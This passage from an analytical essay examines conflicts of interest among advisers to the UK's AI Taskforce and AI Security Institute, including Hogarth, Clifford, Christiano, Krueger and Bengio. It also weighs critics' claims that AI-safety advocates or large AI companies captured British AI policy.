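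The episode is a good argument for publishing registers, although a seat on an advisory board does not prove that Clifford gave biased advice. The journalists could notice a missing entry only by checking a public list. Before October 2024 nobody could check Hogarth's interests that way. If he had forgotten an investment, Munby would have had to discover it without help from the journalists, competitors and former colleagues who might have known about it.

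Sovereign AI (2026), a government unit that backs British AI companies, announced in May 2026 that Suzanne Ashman, formerly a general partner at the venture capital firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, would run its £500 million fund. That month an MP asked the government what conflicts of interest might arise from her venture capital career and personal connections, and what it was doing about them. Narayan (2026) answered for the department in *Sovereign AI Fund*, pointing to a three-month competitive recruitment process. Open competition is a good safeguard against favouritism in hiring, but it does not address the interests an appointee already has.

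Sovereign AI published a statement about Ashman's interests in August, about three months after announcing her appointment and well within the six months that the Lords committee had proposed. The statement was much less informative than Hogarth's register. It described the usual recusals but did not name a single company or fund, so it gave outsiders almost no help in judging whether she could properly decide on a particular start-up. Ashman is a civil servant, and the registers that DSIT began to publish in 2024 cover ministerial appointees and board members, so different publication rules may explain the gap. But her influence over individual companies is more direct than Hogarth's, because her fund can invest in them.

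Clifford's case came up again on 2 September 2026, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic. He would be managing director for international affairs and lead the company's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He also planned to remain chair of the research agency ARIA. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* that Anthropic insisted the two roles would not conflict.

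Chi Onwurah, who chairs the equivalent committee in the Commons, disagreed. In a letter to the AI minister on 4 September, she called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and wrote that combining it with ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Clifford announced that he was stepping down as ARIA's chair so that the new job would not become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

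Officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed recusals with Clifford in August. McDonald (2026), the science minister, gave these dates and described the terms in a letter to Onwurah on 18 September, sixteen days after the job became public. This was quicker than the sixteen months in Hogarth's case, but McDonald was answering an MP's questions, and Clifford had already resigned.

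A current job creates a different kind of conflict from shares that someone has already sold. Once Hogarth had sold his Anthropic shares at the June 2023 price, he no longer stood to gain if the company did well, and he had no duty to help it. Clifford would have been working for Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, with a duty to advance the company's interests and with pay and prospects that depended on how well he did so. Unlike a shareholder, he could not have resolved the conflict by selling, and could only have stood aside from particular decisions or left one of the posts. Hogarth's continuing partnership at Plural resembles Clifford's position more closely than Hogarth's old Anthropic shares do, although Plural invests in start-ups and does not build the models that AISI tests.

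ARIA does not test Anthropic's models either, so Clifford had fewer direct opportunities to help his employer than an AISI chair would have had. Even so, McDonald set stricter rules for his last two months at ARIA, where he had agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Clifford had to withdraw from any decision about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. An agency can work like that for two months, but over several years its chair would be much less useful on AI, and it would lose a possible research partner.

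Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald gave no example or test. He wrote that he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the new department's management of conflicts of interest.

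## The claim that the AI safety community had captured UK policy

Many critics of the Taskforce thought that people who feared an AI catastrophe had taken over British AI policy, and some of them thought that this suited the largest AI companies. Hogarth could not have answered either complaint by selling all his shares, because registers, recusals and share sales deal only with what officials own and whom they work for.

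### Three separate charges

Regulatory capture can happen regardless of what an official owns. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have influenced policy in their favour by lobbying ministers, or because officials relied on company staff for technical advice.

Even if no company had lobbied anyone and nobody had made money from the policy, ministers could still have taken nearly all their advice from researchers with the same view of AI, and seldom heard from people who thought discrimination or copyright more urgent. The remedy would be to appoint different people, rather than to sell shares as in a financial conflict of interest.

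Critics often combined these charges. In its October 2023 pamphlet, The Citizens described the Taskforce's members as "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government". In the same sentence it complained that several of them followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Some of the movement's funders and members prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. Such a belief may narrow an adviser's outlook, but it is not a financial interest.

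### What the critics published

Politico published its article on "Silicon Valley doomers" a week after the Taskforce named its first advisers. The House of Lords committee later cited the article as a source for the criticism that talk of catastrophe distracted from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable systems. That October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) made a wider argument about a technology elite with "enormous power to shape the conversation", some of whose members were effective altruists. By December, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) had declared that the "weirdos have captured Westminster".

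The pamphlet from The Citizens is easier to test because it named people and sums of money. Byline Times also published a version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The detailed findings concern Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford, not Hogarth's shares.

### Checking the advisers' ties

Christiano led work on alignment at OpenAI until 2021 and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The Citizens reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. At the time, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) had disclosed all this when it announced the grant. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, another OpenAI researcher, lived in the same house, and that Karnofsky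 was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

A more serious finding was that Christiano was advising a public body that had chosen his own organisation, ARC, as a partner. The UK government announced in September 2023 that the Taskforce would work closely with ARC Evals, ARC's testing arm. This was a conflict of interest regardless of Christiano's views on AI. The government said its normal policy on conflicts covered all appointments, but DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

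He has since returned to OpenAI's governance. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, appointed him to its board while he was a senior technical adviser at the US government's AI testing centre. In his government job, he is to recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which are a large part of such a centre's work. His appointment is not evidence of what he did for Britain in 2023, but it does show how few people in this field have no ties to AI companies.

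Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped the Taskforce to plan its research. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The total matches five grants that The Citizens listed, but the word "personally" is wrong for at least three of them:

- Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for the University of Cambridge to support his machine learning research.
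- Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn for Krueger's research group. The pamphlet gave the figure as $880,000.
- EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $200,000 for computing and researchers' salaries, of which the fund expected to get up to $120,000 back. This is exactly the gap between the two figures for Tallinn's grant, so the pamphlet may have deducted the repayment.

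The largest item on the list, $1 million from Open Philanthropy, is harder to confirm. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names Krueger among 24 recipients of $16.6 million but gives no individual amounts. An equal split would have given each about $690,000, so $1 million is plausible. Academics have reason to care what their funders think, because their research groups depend on the next grant, but money for computers and other people's salaries is a weaker incentive than a personal payment.

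The complaint about Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, mainly concerned Google, which The Citizens said had given his Montreal institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants since 2016. The pamphlet also said Krueger had helped Mila obtain $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2017) confirmed the amount and said $1.6 million of it would support Bengio and his co-investigators. It did not mention Krueger, who was then studying under Bengio, though it had spoken to several of Bengio's students. Open Philanthropy reported a "significant overlap" between Bengio's views on safety and its own, but let him choose his projects even though some of its advisers had doubts about his plans.

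Clifford's ties were commercial. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First, which he co-founded. The Citizens called him "deep in Google money", although the investments it cited came from the two men, not from Google. The Citizens produced no evidence connecting him with effective altruism. Still, Clifford was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and had a business relationship with the head of a company whose models the Taskforce wanted to test. His move to Anthropic in 2026 made the concern about such ties look more reasonable.

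### Whether the advisers formed one school

The pamphlet's findings amount to a charge against British policy only as part of a longer argument, which its writers left largely implicit. It has three premises:

1. The Taskforce's advisers had shared ties and funders.
2. Those ties shaped its agenda.
3. The agenda favoured large AI companies, or displaced work on harms that AI was already causing.

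The advisory board is poor evidence for the opening premise. The UK government named seven initial members, of whom only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers. Three were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Clifford was an investor. Krueger was not on the board.

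The premise fits the research staff and partners better. Early recruits included people from three organisations concerned with severe risks from AI (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI), as well as from DeepMind and Microsoft. The Taskforce's outside partners included Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, but also the security firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two co-founders joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of AI models.

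Shared funders are weaker evidence than they seem, because for years hardly anyone else wanted to pay for this research. Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". A government looking for people with experience of testing for extreme risks would have found that effective altruist grants funded many of them. That explains the overlap, but it also means ministers were drawing on a group whose views much of the academic world did not share.

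When Hogarth appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023, Baroness Harding criticised the board for having no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Mary Warnock, whose inquiry led to Britain's law on embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding thought Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline and doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards.

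Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in post for only 11 weeks and would be adding members. He said Stokes-Lampard brought a different point of view and could speak for a patient who had used ChatGPT to diagnose himself. He also argued that national security risks affected ordinary people, citing the WannaCry cyber-attack, which disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and caused £90 million of damage.

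His answer refutes the idea that the board consisted of effective altruists, but not Harding's objection. A doctor and three security officials brought different professional experience, but none of them was there to argue that biased hiring software mattered more than a possible biological attack. In its account of its first year, the AI Security Institute still described the board's members as "National Security, technical and other specialists".

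### Whether those ties shaped the agenda

The dates count against the idea that the advisers changed the government's mind from inside the Taskforce. Sunak announced the AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, before Hogarth's appointment and three months before the government named the advisory board. Some of the advisers may have been talking to officials informally by then, but the companies were talking to officials too. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). If such a briefing persuaded Sunak, the influence came from the head of a large AI company rather than a network of grant-funded academics.

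The advisers had more influence over what the Taskforce studied, because the government had recruited them for that purpose. Krueger helped to define the research programme before the summit, and ARC Evals was to assess "risks just beyond the frontier". *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported in October that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Advisers who had worked on such harms for years probably strengthened this emphasis, although no minutes or emails showing this have come to light.

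The funders' intentions are better documented. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it expected organisations such as OpenAI to help raise the "profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk" and to shape policy discussions if powerful AI seemed near. Its partnership with OpenAI included a board seat for Karnofsky. The movement wanted political influence, as many charities do, but that does not mean it captured the government.

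There is better evidence that other views lost influence. On 7 July 2023, less than three weeks after announcing Hogarth's appointment, DSIT announced that it had disbanded the AI Council, an independent body that had advised the government since 2019. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the council, told the Communications and Digital Committee that he had convened a group to suggest projects to the Taskforce. The group's suggestions included work with the call centres that deal with the public, and none concerned defence, but the Taskforce began with national security.

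Hogarth called this "a sequencing challenge" and said the opportunities would follow once the risks were under control. Lawrence was "very supportive" of a taskforce with senior backing but wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work. His account suggests the agenda narrowed during 2023, but it does not show that effective altruism was responsible, because GCHQ had its own reasons to worry about cyber-attacks.

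### Who gained from the agenda

In The Citizens' version of the argument, large companies encouraged fear of a distant apocalypse to divert attention from their present failings and to keep out competitors. Strict safety rules could keep out smaller competitors. If every developer had to pass a test costing £5 million, Google could easily afford it, while a start-up might close.

Britain never introduced such a rule, and the models that the Taskforce and AISI most wanted to test belonged to the largest developers. Hogarth repeated to the Communications and Digital Committee that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and gave the example of OpenAI, which had assessed the safety of GPT-4 itself before releasing it. He thought the attempt was earnest but said that this could not continue, given the power of the technology. In the second progress report, the UK government described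 the Taskforce's work as a step towards "meaningful accountability" for these companies.

The people accused of serving the companies had also criticised them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Krueger faulted the safety community for being "overly optimistic about companies prioritizing safety over competitiveness". In 2025 he founded a non-profit to organise the public against large-scale risks from AI. UKTN (2023) reported that Bengio, when he joined the board, complained of massive investment in making AI more capable and "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public". Hassabis, whose company did stand to gain from rules that excluded competitors, called Meta's criticisms of its AI rivals preposterous, according to a Bloomberg headline that the House of Lords committee cited.

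Large companies could have benefited from voluntarily letting a government body test their models, since this could make them look responsible and give ministers a reason to delay legislation. This explanation of company influence is more convincing than a plot against small firms, and it does not require Bengio or Krueger to have acted in bad faith. It also fits what happened in Britain, which introduced testing quickly but not legal duties.

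The complaint about present harms is separate from the claim of capture, and harder to dismiss. Staff and ministerial attention are limited, so preparing tests for biological weapons leaves less of both for investigating unfair decisions about benefits. Some of the work also addressed present harms, such as fraud and cyber-attacks. But Hogarth acknowledged that he had put national security first, and critics could reasonably disagree with that choice without proving that anyone had paid to influence it.

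### What the Lords committee concluded

The House of Lords committee took up these complaints in paragraphs 43 to 49 of its February 2024 report. It thought capture might occur through lobbying, or because officials without technical knowledge came to rely on a small pool of private experts. It added that groupthink, in which no one systematically challenges the dominant view, could cause similar problems. The committee called the risk of capture "real and growing" but did not find that capture had taken place.

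Several of the witnesses cited in this passage had commercial interests in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz, the American venture capital firm that warned of a "government-protected cartel" built on "speculative claims of AI risk", invests in AI start-ups, including the French open-model developer Mistral. Strict rules on powerful models could reduce the value of such investments. The committee also cited OpenUK, which promotes open technology, and Nquiring Minds, a British technology company. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, had less to gain. The committee remarked that the arguments over open and closed models reflected "stakeholders' particular interests".

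Lawrence holds a professorship named after DeepMind, but he still warned against big technology companies. The committee quoted his remark about "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". In the transcript, he immediately added that there were also "serious and important points around security", including the danger of bad actors obtaining powerful models. The shortened quotation makes him sound more one-sided than he was, because he was describing a difficult choice.

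The committee cited only two press articles, one of them from Politico, for its statement that people focused on catastrophic risk might be dominating the debate. It criticised policy more firmly elsewhere in the report, concluding that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and that fears of human extinction were exaggerated. This is the strongest official support for the charge that a school of thought had captured policy. Yet the committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and called it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms, so it evidently did not regard testing as a favour to the companies.

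It proposed that officials measure how new policies affected competition, invite outsiders to challenge their reasoning, improve their own technical knowledge and consult publicly on proposed standards. When the committee asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, what DSIT was doing about capture, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies but did not suggest stronger governance. His answer addressed one possible effect of capture, but not the danger that ministers were hearing too few points of view.

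### What later events suggest

AISI changed its name in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Even if people whose main fear was human extinction had captured British policy in 2023, these changes suggest that they did not keep control for long. But the renamed institute still left out bias, one of the present harms that critics had accused it of neglecting. The critics were right about the neglect, but it continued under a different government with different priorities, so effective altruism explains at most part of it.

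Bengio's later work for the government is also evidence both for and against the claim of capture. He chaired DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which confirms his standing. But 100 experts contributed to the report, and a panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union supported him, a much wider group than the seven people who first advised Hogarth.

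The evidence of company influence has grown since 2023. In February 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which made the government a potential customer of a company whose models AISI tests. In October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office, Sunak became an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government on their behalf until two years after he left office. Neither event proves that Anthropic influenced the decisions of 2023, and Sunak said he would give his pay to charity. But a minister who expects to work for AI companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and Hogarth's divestment could not remove that incentive.

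Companies also adapted easily to a change of government. The New Statesman reported that Hassabis had discussed AI with Sunak as a possible threat to humanity, but presented it to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution to the government's problems. Such access supports the charge that companies had influence, but weakens the claim that this influence depended on spreading fear. Shearer and Davies (2026) argue in the journal *Renewal* that Labour's approach risks strengthening technology monopolies, and they quote its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, on the need for "a sense of humility" in government. Their criticism of corporate power resembles that of 2023, but they are criticising a policy of promoting AI for growth.

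In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly refused to submit a model for testing in Britain. If so, it was hardly treating AISI as a friendly body that would endorse its products, which counts against the cruder versions of the capture claim. But a company that can decline an inspection has considerable power over the inspector, and technical expertise inside AISI would not change that.

Only Parliament could make testing compulsory for companies. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the handful of firms developing the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Britain still had no law devoted to frontier AI. Many people in the safety community had wanted compulsory testing, so its absence is strong evidence against the claim that they controlled policy. The absence fits better with company influence, although ministers who wanted investment and feared falling behind the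 United States might have delayed a bill without any lobbying.
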